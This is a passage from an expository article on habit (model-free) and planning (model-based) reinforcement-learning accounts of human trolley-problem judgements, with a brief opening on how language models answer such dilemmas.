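# Habit and planning accounts of human moral error, applied to language models

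## Trolley cases, habits and plans

Computational moral psychology tries to explain moral judgements by finding algorithms that could produce them. Much of its evidence comes from the trolley problem, a family of imagined cases in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. Most people accept turning a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but far fewer accept pushing one person into its path to save the same five. Since about 2013, several psychologists have attributed this difference to how people learn. On their account, people value an act both by how similar acts have turned out before and by what they expect this one to lead to, and the two values can disagree.

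Language models also learn partly from reward, when developers score their responses and make the high-scoring ones more likely. They also treat the lever and the push differently. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on both cases. When the prompt described the scene in full, or asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four approved of pulling the lever in at least 94 percent of their answers. GPT-4o never approved of the push under any of the four wordings, though other models' answers about the push varied a good deal with the wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models from five companies, most of them newer than the OpenAI four, on 100 moral scenarios. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21,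 most of which philosophers also dispute, their agreement was close to chance.

The resemblance between the models' answers and people's answers alone is weak evidence that the learning mechanism said to explain people's answers also explains the models'. A model might have picked up the human pattern from the large amount people have written about trolleys, without reward playing any part. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what pattern the mechanism has to explain, and we need a version of the mechanism precise enough to make predictions.

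### The cases and the usual answers

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the trolley problem in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1976, Thomson compared a trolley driver with a surgeon. The driver, it seems, may steer onto a side track and kill one person instead of five, but the surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to supply organs to five dying patients. Psychologists have since preferred cases that all involve trolleys, because these let them change one feature at a time.

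In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. In the push case, usually called the footbridge dilemma, the bystander stands next to a large man on a bridge over the line. Pushing the man off will kill him, but his body will stop the trolley. The trapdoor case is the same, except that the bystander uses a switch to open a trapdoor under the man instead of pushing him. In the side-track case, as *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes it, the large man stands on a side track, and a switch sends the trolley towards him. This is the switch case with the same victim as the trapdoor case, so that the side-track and trapdoor cases can be compared fairly.

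In all four cases, one person dies and five live. Push and trapdoor differ in whether the bystander uses their own muscles to move the victim. Trapdoor and side-track both need only a switch, but they differ in whether the death is a means or a side effect. A harm is a means if the plan needs it to succeed, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but does not need it. The large man's death is a side effect in side-track, because the five would still live if the side track were empty, but it is a means in trapdoor, because the trolley would kill the five if he were not there.

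In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) surveyed about 5,000 volunteers online, most of them from English-speaking countries. Eighty-nine percent said it was permissible to turn the train, and 11 percent said it was permissible to shove the man. The researchers also wrote two cases that both used a switch and were meant to differ only in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In one, the track loops back towards the five and the victim's body stops the train. In the other, a heavy object behind the victim stops it. Fifty-six percent accepted the harm as a means, and 72 percent accepted it as a side effect. When asked to justify their answers, most people gave no reason that would account for the difference.

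*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a much larger survey of 70,000 people, found the same order but quite different levels. Averaged over countries, 81 percent would sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the push case, and all 42 countries showed that order. Support for the push was 11 percent in the survey by Hauser and colleagues and 51 percent here, so one should be careful about saying that "people reject pushing". Awad and colleagues estimate that about a third of their volunteers were young, college-educated men, and they point to other data in which people born after 1990 accept such sacrifices more often. They also asked what the man in the picture should do, whereas Hauser and colleagues had asked what was permissible.

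The order is the stable finding, so it is what a theory has to explain. Awad and colleagues take its universality as a reason to look for basic cognitive processes behind it. A later paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, notes a similar result from 45 countries but objects that nobody has supplied evidence linking the order to such processes. The objection seems fair, because adults everywhere presumably scold children for pushing people, and a lesson that every culture teaches would produce a shared order as well as an inborn rule would.

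In 2009, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues tested which features of the push make people judge it less acceptable, in experiments that Greene (2016), *Solving the Trolley Problem*, reprints with a commentary. Each subject read one version of the case and rated the act's moral acceptability on a nine-point scale. Pushing the man by hand scored 3.89 and pushing him with a pole scored 4.15, a difference well within chance. Dropping him through a trapdoor scored 5.14 with the switch beside him and 5.02 with the switch far away. Touching the victim and standing near him therefore seemed to make no difference. Personal force, meaning force on the victim generated by the agent's own muscles, lowered the ratings.

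Personal force alone was not enough either. In another pair of cases, the victim stands on a narrow bridge between the agent and a switch that will save the five. The rating was 6.25 when the agent ran for the switch and knocked the victim off on the way, but 4.98 when the agent deliberately pushed the victim aside to get there. On this evidence, force matters mainly when the agent uses it deliberately as part of the plan.

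The same experiments cast some doubt on Hauser and colleagues' finding about harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Greene's team gave the two loop cases to new subjects and got almost identical ratings, about 5.9 for each. They suspected that the earlier difference came from the wording, which called the victim "a heavy object" only in the means version. But when they reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an older study, harm as a means scored lower than harm as a side effect even without personal force, 3.58 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale. The distinction between means and side effect probably has some effect of its own, but a smaller one than the contrast between switch and push suggests.

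### Names for the answers

In this literature, a deontological judgement means refusing to harm one person to save more people, and a utilitarian judgement means accepting that harm. The terms come from moral philosophy, where deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and utilitarian theories hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. In the experiments, though, the terms label only a person's answer, which can come about in many ways.

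Someone who refuses to push a person in front of a trolley because a human body probably wouldn't stop it has reached a deontological judgement by reasoning entirely about consequences. Greene's team found signs of such reasoning when they asked subjects how likely the act was to turn out worse than the story said. Subjects who thought this more likely rated the act less acceptable. The researchers warn that subjects may have made up these estimates afterwards to justify their verdicts, but any single refusal could still have come from reasoning about consequences.

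The utilitarian label has the same weakness. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of course notes on this research, cites the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, who hold that a judgement should be called utilitarian only if it has been shown to change with the consequences, and deontological only if it has been shown to respond to moral norms. Very few trolley studies meet that standard. Himmelreich adds that people who accept sacrificing one for five sometimes do so out of selfish or antisocial attitudes, which have little to do with impartial concern for everyone's good. GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" to every version of the lever question, including one that swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its seemingly perfect utilitarian record on the usual question doesn't show that it was responding to the consequences.

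### Emotion against reason

Greene's dual-process account, first published in 2001, was for years the leading explanation of the trolley pattern. It attributes people's verdicts to an automatic emotional aversion to harming someone at close quarters and a slower, controlled process that favours saving more lives. In the switch case the emotional response is weak, so the controlled process determines the verdict. In the push case the two conflict, and many people follow the emotional response.

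Several of the account's predictions were correct. Giving people a second mental task to do at the same time slows their utilitarian answers but not their other answers. Time pressure makes utilitarian answers rarer when the sacrifice would save few people, but not when it would save very many. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to bring feeling into decisions, are less inclined than others to refuse the push. These results are good evidence for two processes of some sort, though "emotion" and "reason" may not be the right names for them.

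The problem with dividing the two answers between an emotional process and a cold one is that both answers require value and information processing. Knowing that five deaths are more than one doesn't by itself move anyone to throw a switch. The deaths have to matter to the person counting, so the supposedly cold process must carry value too. The supposedly emotional process has to respond much more to the push than to the trapdoor. To do that, it needs fairly intricate information processing, because the mind must first work out who is applying force to whom and whether the plan needs the victim's death.

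A better division would have both processes carry value and process information, with one valuing the act and the other the outcome. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs and animals can learn to choose well from reward and punishment, already had two algorithms that differ in this way. Greene now calls the account of harm aversion built on them the most promising theory available. Unlike personal force, it can explain why people dislike firing a fake gun at someone, an act that involves no pushing and that they know is harmless.

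### Storing a value for an act

Model-free learning stores a value for each action in each situation from past reward, without representing what the action leads to. The stored action value, written Q(s,a), is a single number for taking action a in situation s. The situation matters: swinging a hammer at a nail and swinging it at somebody's shin are the same movement, and they need separate entries with very different numbers. The best-known algorithm of this type, Q-learning, dates from 1989. After each action it revises the entry for that action by the rule

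Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the learner's new situation. max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value stored for any action a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the action seems to have been worth this time and the value the learner had stored for it. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the learner closes at each step.

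Suppose an action with a stored value of 1.3 now brings a reward of 2.0, and nothing further happens, so the γ term is zero. The prediction error is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.3, the new value is 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.51. A second reward of 2.0 raises it to 1.66 and a third to 1.76, in smaller steps as the error shrinks. The learner doesn't need to remember the individual rewards, because the stored value summarizes them, with recent rewards weighted most. If the rewards then stop, the value also falls gradually, to 1.23, 0.86 and 0.60, so the action still looks worth taking after three failures in a row.

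So far, this explains how an action gets its value from an immediate reward. Most useful actions lead to reward only later, after other actions, and the γ term accounts for this by treating arrival somewhere valuable as if it were a reward. For example, suppose an animal must walk down a corridor and then open a box that always contains food worth 1. Both actions start with a value of zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

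| Run | Value of walking down the corridor | Value of opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On the first run, only opening the box gains value, because only that action leads directly to food. On the second run, walking to the box also gains value, although it brings no food itself, because it leads to an action now worth 0.50. After enough runs, the value of walking settles at 0.9 and the value of opening the box at 1. In a longer chain, value would pass back in the same way, one action at a time, from the reward to the first step.

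The brain seems to have something like this. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) summarises evidence that brief changes in the firing of midbrain dopamine cells accompany the learning of action values from reward. For moral judgement, the most important fact about the table is that it has no entry for food and none recording that the corridor leads to the box. The animal walks because walking has a high number. Past outcomes produced that number, but they can't be identified from it.

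### Working out a value from outcomes

Model-based learning builds a model of what actions lead to, and chooses by the value of the predicted outcomes. For a single decision the calculation is the familiar one of expected value:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability, according to the learner's model, that action a will produce outcome o, and U(o) is how good or bad that outcome is. The learner multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results. If an outcome calls for another choice, the learner finds the best action there in the same way and uses that action's value to evaluate the outcome, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures.

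A person on the footbridge may doubt that pushing the man would stop the trolley. If each death counts as −1, doing nothing is worth −5. Pushing him kills one person if it stops the trolley, which has probability p, and six if it fails. The expected value of pushing is therefore −p − 6(1 − p), or 5p − 6, which is better than −5 only when p is above 0.2. Someone who weighs only consequences, but gives the man's body a one in ten chance of stopping the trolley, would refuse to push, and a researcher would record a deontological judgement.

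A model-free learner needs a great deal of experience beforehand but almost no computation at the moment of choice, when it compares a few stored numbers. A model-based learner has to search through possible sequences of actions when it chooses. With four possible actions at each step and ten steps to plan, there are more than a million sequences, and Crockett notes that the search can become intractable when the decision tree branches too much. Planners therefore have to leave part of the tree unsearched.

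The effort of planning makes an agent more flexible. Suppose the animal could be told that the box now holds poison. A planner would change U for that outcome, which would immediately change the value of every action leading to the box. A model-free learner couldn't use this information. It would have to open the box, be poisoned, lower the stored value of opening it, and then walk down the corridor several more times before the value of walking there fell too. But a planner does only as well as its model. If the model is wrong about where the corridor leads, the planner will go to the wrong place, while a model-free learner might already have found the food by trial and error.

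Habit and planning usually lead to the same choice, because actions that have turned out well tend to do so again. They can also work together. Crockett describes a class of algorithms, called Dyna, in which a model generates simulated trials and the learner updates its stored values from them as if they had really happened. This makes it harder to infer the mechanism from behaviour, because a learner whose stored values were trained on good simulations can look far-sighted even though it predicts nothing at the moment of choice.

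### Telling the two apart

The algorithms usually lead to the same choice, so an experimenter has to build a situation in which they lead to different ones. The two standard ways to do this use only the learner's choices, so an experimenter can in principle apply them to any learner, including one whose workings nobody understands.

The older test, the devaluation test, makes an outcome worthless after training and checks whether the learner still acts to get it. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes it out of the box, feeds it until it will eat no more, and puts it back. A rat that predicts food from pressing, and does not want food, has no reason to press. Rats do stop under some conditions, but under others they keep pressing for food they no longer want. A model-free learner would keep pressing because its update rule changes the value of pressing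 only after a press and its result, and the rat ate its fill outside the box. This holds even if being full counts as a new situation with its own entry, because the rat has never pressed the lever while full. That entry does not exist yet, and the nearest one dates from when the rat was hungry.

In a careful test, the experimenter also withholds the food while measuring the rat's pressing. Otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing brings something it doesn't want, and would eventually stop even if it acted purely from habit. Gillan and colleagues took the same precaution in a test with people. Their 90 participants earned gold coins in one game and silver coins in another, and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, a message told them that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn them nothing. The games then continued with the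 results hidden. Someone acting on the expected outcome would stop paying for the useless coins, while someone acting from habit would keep playing both games.

Researchers call this kind of persistence a habit, but the persistence does not show how the habit came about. Gillan and colleagues point out that a person may fail the test because the stored values are strong, because planning is weak, or both. Practice, stress and a looser link between action and outcome all make failure more common, but the test cannot show whether any of them strengthens the stored values or weakens planning.

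The two-step task measures learning directly, using rare transitions to make model-free and model-based learners respond differently to the same outcome. In a simple version, the participant chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent of the time, and right does the reverse. Each screen then pays out a coin with a probability that drifts slowly over the session, so the participant has to keep learning.

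Suppose that both screens have been paying out about half the time. The participant picks left, gets the rare transition to blue, and wins a coin. What should happen next? For a model-free learner the case is simple: left came before a coin, so left goes up. With a learning rate of 0.4 its value rises from 0.5 to 0.7, right stays at 0.5, and the learner picks left again. (The usual model of the task credits the coin to the first choice directly, without waiting for value to pass back a link at a time.)

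A model-based learner instead raises its estimate for the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves pink at 0.5. It then values each choice by how likely it is to lead to each screen. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so the learner switches to right even though it was rewarded after choosing left. If the blue screen had given no reward, its estimate would have dropped to 0.3, making left worth 0.44 and right 0.36, and the learner would have stayed with left.

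| What happened after the first choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no coin | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, coin | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no coin | Switches | Repeats |

Only the rare transitions distinguish model-free learning from planning. Over many trials, the experimenter measures whether a coin makes people repeat their choice regardless of the transition, which is a sign of model-free learning, or whether the coin's effect depends on the transition, which is a sign of planning. People usually show some of each. In Gillan and colleagues' study, both effects were present, but the effect of reward regardless of transition was more than eight times as large as the effect that depended on it.

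The same participants had also taken the devaluation test, so the researchers could compare the two measures. Those who planned more in the two-step task were better at giving up the worthless coins, but the strength of participants' model-free learning did not predict how well they did. So when someone keeps making a choice that no longer serves its purpose, we should hesitate to infer a powerful stored value, because the person may instead be planning less.

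The two-step task has weaknesses of its own. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that altering the task's structure can change what each strategy predicts, so the pattern in the table does not automatically carry over to a new version. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a study of mice, the transition probabilities changed over time. A planner therefore had to learn from each transition as well as each reward, and the expected pattern of repeating and switching differed from the standard one. Perhaps more awkwardly, simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning earns no more money in the original task than repeating whatever last paid. A participant who shows little sign of planning there may be able to plan but have found it not worth the effort.

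## How habit and planning explain the trolley cases

In 2013, two psychologists used stored values and planning to explain the trolley judgements. Fiery Cushman relied almost entirely on these two ways of valuing an act. Crockett added a third influence, the Pavlovian response, which is a fixed tendency to approach what predicts good and hold back from what predicts harm. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) examines Cushman's version closely and argues that parts of it lack support.

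Both accounts assume that people store action values. On a rival view, apparent model-free habits come from a planner choosing a ready-made sequence of actions. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments to distinguish model-free habit from action sequences and found evidence of both in the same people.

### Why pushing differs from switching

On Cushman's account, planning favours acting in both the switch and the push case if each life counts about equally, because acting leads to one death and not acting leads to five. Planning doesn't require that weighting, and someone who cared mainly about staying out of prison could plan just as well and leave the switch alone. The difference between the cases comes from the stored values. Pushing a person has a negative stored value because when people have pushed someone on a playground, or seen it done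 in a film, it has usually ended in tears or punishment. Throwing a switch has no such history, so almost nothing opposes the plan.

The negative value must be attached to pushing itself. A learned association between pushing and harm would explain very little, because people are already told that pushing the man will kill him and that five others will die if he isn't pushed. Someone who only expected pushing to cause harm would weigh that harm against the five deaths and push. A stored value contains no prediction about this man or this trolley, so learning that the push will save five people doesn't change it.

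This would also explain why most people in Hauser and colleagues' survey could not justify the difference between their answers, since a stored value doesn't preserve the events that produced it. Cushman suggests that people who have to defend such a judgement use planning, and therefore search for bad consequences. For example, people who condemn sex between consenting adult siblings often mention birth defects or later regret, even when the story rules out any harm. Cushman thinks this aversion is at least partly inborn, so on his account model-free learning explains only some aversions to acts.

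Stored values guide a person's own choices, but trolley questions usually ask what somebody else may do, so Cushman's account must also explain how stored values affect judgments of other people. Cushman proposes that people imagine performing the act themselves and judge the other person by how much they would mind doing it. Ayars objects that people can strongly mind an act without thinking it wrong. Someone who lives through an armed robbery in a favourite café may dread cafés for years, but will not think worse of the customers. Ayars suggests that people condemn an act they are averse to only when they also see that it breaks a moral rule. If that is right, stored values might still explain why some violations seem so much worse than others, but people would also need to represent rules, and much of the appeal of Cushman's account was that it did not need them.

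### Harm as a means

The trapdoor case involves no pushing, so a bad history with pushing can't explain why people judge it more harshly than the side-track case. Cushman's explanation is that people also store values for choosing subgoals. For example, someone making coffee may need to get milk first. If getting milk has worked out well on other mornings, choosing that subgoal acquires a positive value, and the person doesn't have to compare it with everything else they could do next. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites some support for this from brain imaging studies, which found prediction errors for subgoals as well as for overall goals.

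In the trapdoor case, the plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so the agent has to adopt the subgoal "harm a person". That subgoal has a negative stored value because adopting it has usually led to a distressed victim and a reprimand. In the side-track case, the agent needs only the subgoal "divert the trolley", which has no such history. In the footbridge case, both the act of pushing and the subgoal have negative stored values, which fits Greene's finding about deliberate force.

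Ayars argues that this explanation makes the wrong comparison. The agent in the side-track case also knowingly harms a person, so it isn't enough that diverting a trolley may have a better history than harming a person. Cushman's account needs an extra premise to show that harming someone on purpose has a worse history than harming someone knowingly.

One possible explanation is that stored values attach only to what people aim at, not to what they merely foresee. A 2015 experiment by Cushman and Adam Morris comes close to testing this. Participants chose between numbers, and choosing either 1 or 3 usually led to a blue screen. When choosing 1 unexpectedly led to a green screen and a large reward, participants became more likely to choose 3 on the next trial. They had apparently credited the reward to the goal of getting blue rather than to the number they chose. But they both aimed at blue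 and foresaw it, so Ayars concludes that the result can't show which of the two mattered. Other data count against the explanation. People who strongly dislike acting out harmless versions of violent acts were also slightly less willing to approve of flipping the switch, as if foreseen harm had a negative stored value too. It would also be odd for learning to work this way, since a child burnt while touching a fire on purpose ought to hesitate before reaching into one for a dropped piece of food, even though touching the fire is no longer the aim.

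The other possible explanation is that intended harm leads to worse results for the person who causes it than foreseen harm does. The victim suffers equally either way, so the difference would have to lie in the punishment. Ayars doubts that there is much difference, because people seldom excuse harm that someone foresaw. If you pull one thing off a shelf knowing that the rest will fall and break, you can expect trouble. This doesn't seem to rule the explanation out. Stored values reflect average results, so the explanation only requires foreseen harm to bring milder punishment on average, and saying "I wasn't trying to break it" may well soften a scolding. Neither Cushman nor Ayars offers data on whether it does.

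### Harm by doing nothing

People generally judge it worse to give someone a fatal poison than to withhold the antidote. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action worse than equal harm by inaction. A planner who cares only about the death would judge the two equally bad.

Cushman's explanation relies on how the brain selects actions. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, contain "go" processes that promote an action and "no-go" processes that inhibit it. A learner who is punished for an action mainly stores a negative value for that action, and does not store a positive value for doing nothing. Giving someone poison therefore has a strong negative value, while withholding an antidote has none because there is no action to attach a value to. People can judge withholding the antidote to be wrong only through planning.

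*Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence that complicates this. In the study, 47 adults learned by trial and error how to respond to four abstract pictures. Pressing a button usually won £1 with one picture and usually avoided losing £1 with another. To win with the third picture or avoid losing with the fourth, participants had to not press the button. The model that best fitted their choices stored separate values for pressing and not pressing. Activity in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, rose with the value of pressing and fell with the value of not pressing.

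So people can store values for inaction, at least when not pressing is one of two options and money depends on the choice. Outside such tasks, a person is failing to do countless things at any moment, and it is hard to see how a learner would store a value for each. Cushman's explanation might therefore hold in a weaker form, in which inaction gains less value than action does. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* found an asymmetry of this sort in a similar task. Participants later preferred pictures that had required a response to pictures that had required restraint, by more than the outcomes could explain. But this is extra liking for action, and explaining omission bias requires extra dislike of harmful action.

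### Values for acts never performed

Few people have pushed a man off a bridge or shot anyone. A general value for pushing people may explain the footbridge case, but most people have no personal history with guns. Cushman proposes that they learn from observation and instruction. There is good evidence that people learn fear this way. People who have only watched someone else get a shock after a signal, or only heard that a shock will follow, sweat when they see the signal themselves. The evidence that people learn stored action values this way is weaker. Several studies found prediction errors in the striatum when people watched others being rewarded, but the signals were smaller than for people's own rewards. Ayars cites a study that found none in the part of the striatum thought to learn action values.

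Crockett adds that imagination can change stored values, as simulated trials do in Dyna. When a parent explains that pushing people can badly hurt them, the child gains a model of what pushing does. The child can then imagine pushing someone and lower the stored value of pushing without having done it. Animals may do something similar. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes how brain activity in resting or sleeping animals replays recent experience forwards and backwards, which some researchers interpret as a planner training stored values.

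In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) found that people's knowledge of what causes what can alter their stored values. They used a version of the two-step task in which participants first chose between two coloured shapes. Participants knew that only the colour affected which options came next, but the researchers asked them to rate how rewarding particular shapes were. The ratings rose with reward, but they also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which suggests that participants' model of the task had affected them. This second effect did not appear in people who had not been told how the task worked. The rewards were all real, so the experiment doesn't show that purely imagined outcomes would also alter stored values. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman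 and Otto also point to evidence that habit and planning are more intertwined than a simple competition would suggest.

If Dyna is right, thinking can change a habit. Crockett concludes that deontological judgements could adapt when planning detects that the world has changed. Suppose, for example, that pushing a person has a stored value of −6, and that someone keeps imagining the footbridge case exactly as told, with pushing worth 4 more than doing nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first imagined push raises the stored value to −5, the second raises it to −4.1, and the ninth brings it just above zero. But a realistic daydream would probably include the man's screams, which would make the imagined result worse and the change smaller.

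### Adding a Pavlovian response

In a Pavlovian response, people and animals learn what predicts harm, but their reaction to the prediction is fixed. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of pigeons that peck at a light because it predicts food, and go on pecking even when each peck cancels the food. A prediction of harm usually suppresses action instead. Crockett suggests that harming someone by physical contact produces especially strong predictions of harm, such as a frightened face or a scream. This would give people a second reason, besides the history of pushing, to prefer the trapdoor to the push.

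Pavlovian responses show up clearly in the button-pressing task. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* used the same four conditions, and participants who had taken a placebo were successful on the following shares of trials:

| | Correct to press | Correct not to press |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | 96% | 54% |
| To avoid losing money | 78% | 86% |

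Participants pressed too readily when they could win and held back too readily when they could lose. Guitart-Masip and colleagues had found the same pattern, and they captured it by adding two terms to the stored value of pressing:

W(press) = Q(press) + b + πV(s)

Here b is a general bias towards pressing, V(s) is how good or bad the picture's results have been on average, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian response. V(s) is negative for a picture that predicts losses, so it counts against pressing even when pressing is the correct choice.

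Crockett's account of moral judgement works in much the same way, with a planning value in the sum. Crockett describes the three systems as experts who each vote for an action, but the "votes" are just numbers. One adds the planning, stored and Pavlovian values for each option and converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax function. With two options, this is

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

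where D is the total for acting minus the total for not acting, and β sets how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher total. If β is zero, the choice is random.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Doing nothing counts as zero, β is 1, and there is no Pavlovian response yet.

| | Push | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Planning value | +4 | +4 |
| Stored value | −6 | −0.5 |
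| Total | −2 | +3.5 |
| Probability of acting | 12% | 97% |

A Pavlovian value of −1 for acting in both cases would lower the probabilities to 5 and 92 percent. Less consistent choice would bring them closer together, to 27 and 85 percent with β at 0.5 and no Pavlovian response. We could easily choose numbers that reproduce a survey result, so we would learn little from a good match. The structure is useful because it allows a single difference in stored value to reverse the majority answer while the planning value stays the same.

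Adding the two values also can't produce a prohibition that holds however great the benefit. If pushing killed one person and saved seven, the planning value would be +6, the total would be zero, and the person deciding would be as likely to push as not. If pushing saved more, they would usually push. Yet most people say that buying and selling organs is wrong whatever good it might do. To explain such prohibitions, the accounts would need extremely negative stored values or something other than a sum.

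Crockett argues that the framework can explain results from drug and stress studies. Researchers have linked Pavlovian responses to threat with the brain chemical serotonin, and a drug that enhances serotonin makes deontological judgements more common. Stress, which shifts people from planning towards habit, also makes these judgements more common. The link with serotonin may not be so simple, though. In the button-pressing study just described, participants who took citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, correctly held back on 75 percent of trials that threatened a loss, compared with 86 percent in the placebo group. This is the opposite of what one would expect if serotonin strengthened restraint under threat, although the results varied a good deal within each group.

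### Cutting a plan short

Crockett attributes the distinction people make between harm as a means and harm as a side effect to a Pavlovian response, not to stored values for subgoals. In this account, the response can suppress steps of thought as well as movements. When a planner searching a decision tree reaches something bad, the response may stop the search there. Researchers call this pruning because it removes everything beyond that point in the tree.

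The idea comes from Huys and colleagues, who taught 46 people to move between six positions on a screen. Each move won or lost money, and participants had to plan between two and eight moves to earn as much as possible. Some moves lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group, and were sometimes followed by a move that gained 140 pence. In the 140-pence group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so participants lost no money by ignoring the moves that came after it. In the other two groups, ignoring those moves, or "pruning" them, reduced participants' earnings, but they did it about as much. The researchers estimated that 40 of the 46 were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than after other moves. Pruning remained after the researchers allowed for the possibility that losses mattered more to people than gains.

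If the rescue of five people counts as +5 and the death of one as −1, then without pruning, acting is worth 4 in both the side-track and the trapdoor case. Suppose, again for illustration, that the planner gives a weight of 0.2 to the first death on a branch and to everything after it. In the side-track case, the rescue and the death are on separate branches, so only the death loses weight, and acting is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death, so both lose weight, and acting is worth 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8.

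Pruning of this kind weakens the case for acting, but the trapdoor plan never scores below zero, whatever the weight. A refusal requires something else that counts against acting, even if only slightly. For example, a Pavlovian value of −1 would bring the trapdoor total to −0.2 and leave the side-track total at 3.8.

In the version that Huys and colleagues tested, unlike Crockett's, the planner counts the loss in full and discounts only what comes after it. The side-track plan would then be worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the trapdoor plan −1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0. With any weight below 0.2, the trapdoor plan would be worse than doing nothing, so pruning alone could produce a refusal in this version.

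The explanation looks fragile for two reasons. First, it works only if people think of saving the five as a gain. If they count deaths instead, as in the earlier footbridge calculation, there is no gain after the man's death for pruning to remove, and the trapdoor and side-track plans come out equal. Second, the trolley tree is very small. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, people often looked past a large loss when it came early in a short sequence, but mostly failed to when it lay deep in a long one. So one would expect the least pruning in a choice between two options whose results the story spells out.

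### Where the accounts disagree

Cushman and Crockett agree that a bad history with pushing makes people reluctant to push, but they disagree about why people are reluctant to use harm as a means. If Cushman is right, people are reluctant because they have learned that setting out to harm others ends badly. If Crockett is right, people should show a similar reluctance whenever a plan reaches a good outcome through a bad one, even if only money is at stake, and those who prune most in a money task should distinguish most sharply between the trapdoor and the side track. Ayars grants that the objection about intended and foreseen harm has less force against Crockett, whose explanation depends on where the harm comes in the plan, not on how people were punished for it.

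The two accounts also give different reasons for preferring inaction. On Cushman's account, people avoid a particular harmful act because it carries a negative value. On the Pavlovian account, the prospect of harm makes people less likely to act at all, so they should also be slow to perform a harmless rescue, such as pressing a button that stops the trolley before it hits anyone. The participants who failed to press a button that would have saved them money made this kind of mistake.

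### What the accounts predict about people

Both accounts predict that people will judge typical ways of harming someone more harshly than unusual ones, because people have less experience with the unusual ones. Cushman compares pushing a man off the bridge with one's hands to pushing him with one's buttocks, using equal force. Ayars points out that the second version is funny, which might soften people's judgement for a different reason. Pushing with a long pole is also unusual, Ayars adds, but it did not make the act significantly more acceptable in Greene's experiments. Ayars also derives the prediction that nudging a man off the very edge should seem better than shoving him hard, because light nudges rarely hurt anyone, but doubts that people see it that way.

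People should also dislike harmless imitations of harm, such as hitting a realistic doll against a table. Someone who knows it is a doll expects no bad outcome, so planning gives them no reason to avoid hitting it, but the act resembles others that have a negative stored value. The aversion should be stronger when people perform the act than when they watch it, since watching involves no action of their own. Cushman and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2012.

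The prediction most specific to learning is that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge the same case differently. In the illustration above, changing the stored value of pushing from −6 to −3 raises the probability of a push from 12 to 73 percent. Ayars expects people with more experience of physical force, or worse experience of it, to condemn the push more. But how often someone has pushed people may matter less than Ayars supposes. With a learning rate of 0.3, ten equally bad results bring a stored value within 3 percent of its final level, so further experience of the same kind hardly changes it. A better test would compare people for whom pushing had different consequences, such as children whose parents always punished it and children who usually got away with it.

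## Experiments on human moral learning and their critics

Researchers can't assign some children to parents who punish pushing and others to parents who ignore it, so most tests of the habit and planning accounts have been less direct. Some measure how much people dislike harmless acts that look like violent ones. Others use a game to estimate how much someone plans and check whether people who plan more answer moral questions differently. Experimenters have only recently started showing people good or bad results of their own moral choices and recording how their later choices change.

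### Disliking harmless acts

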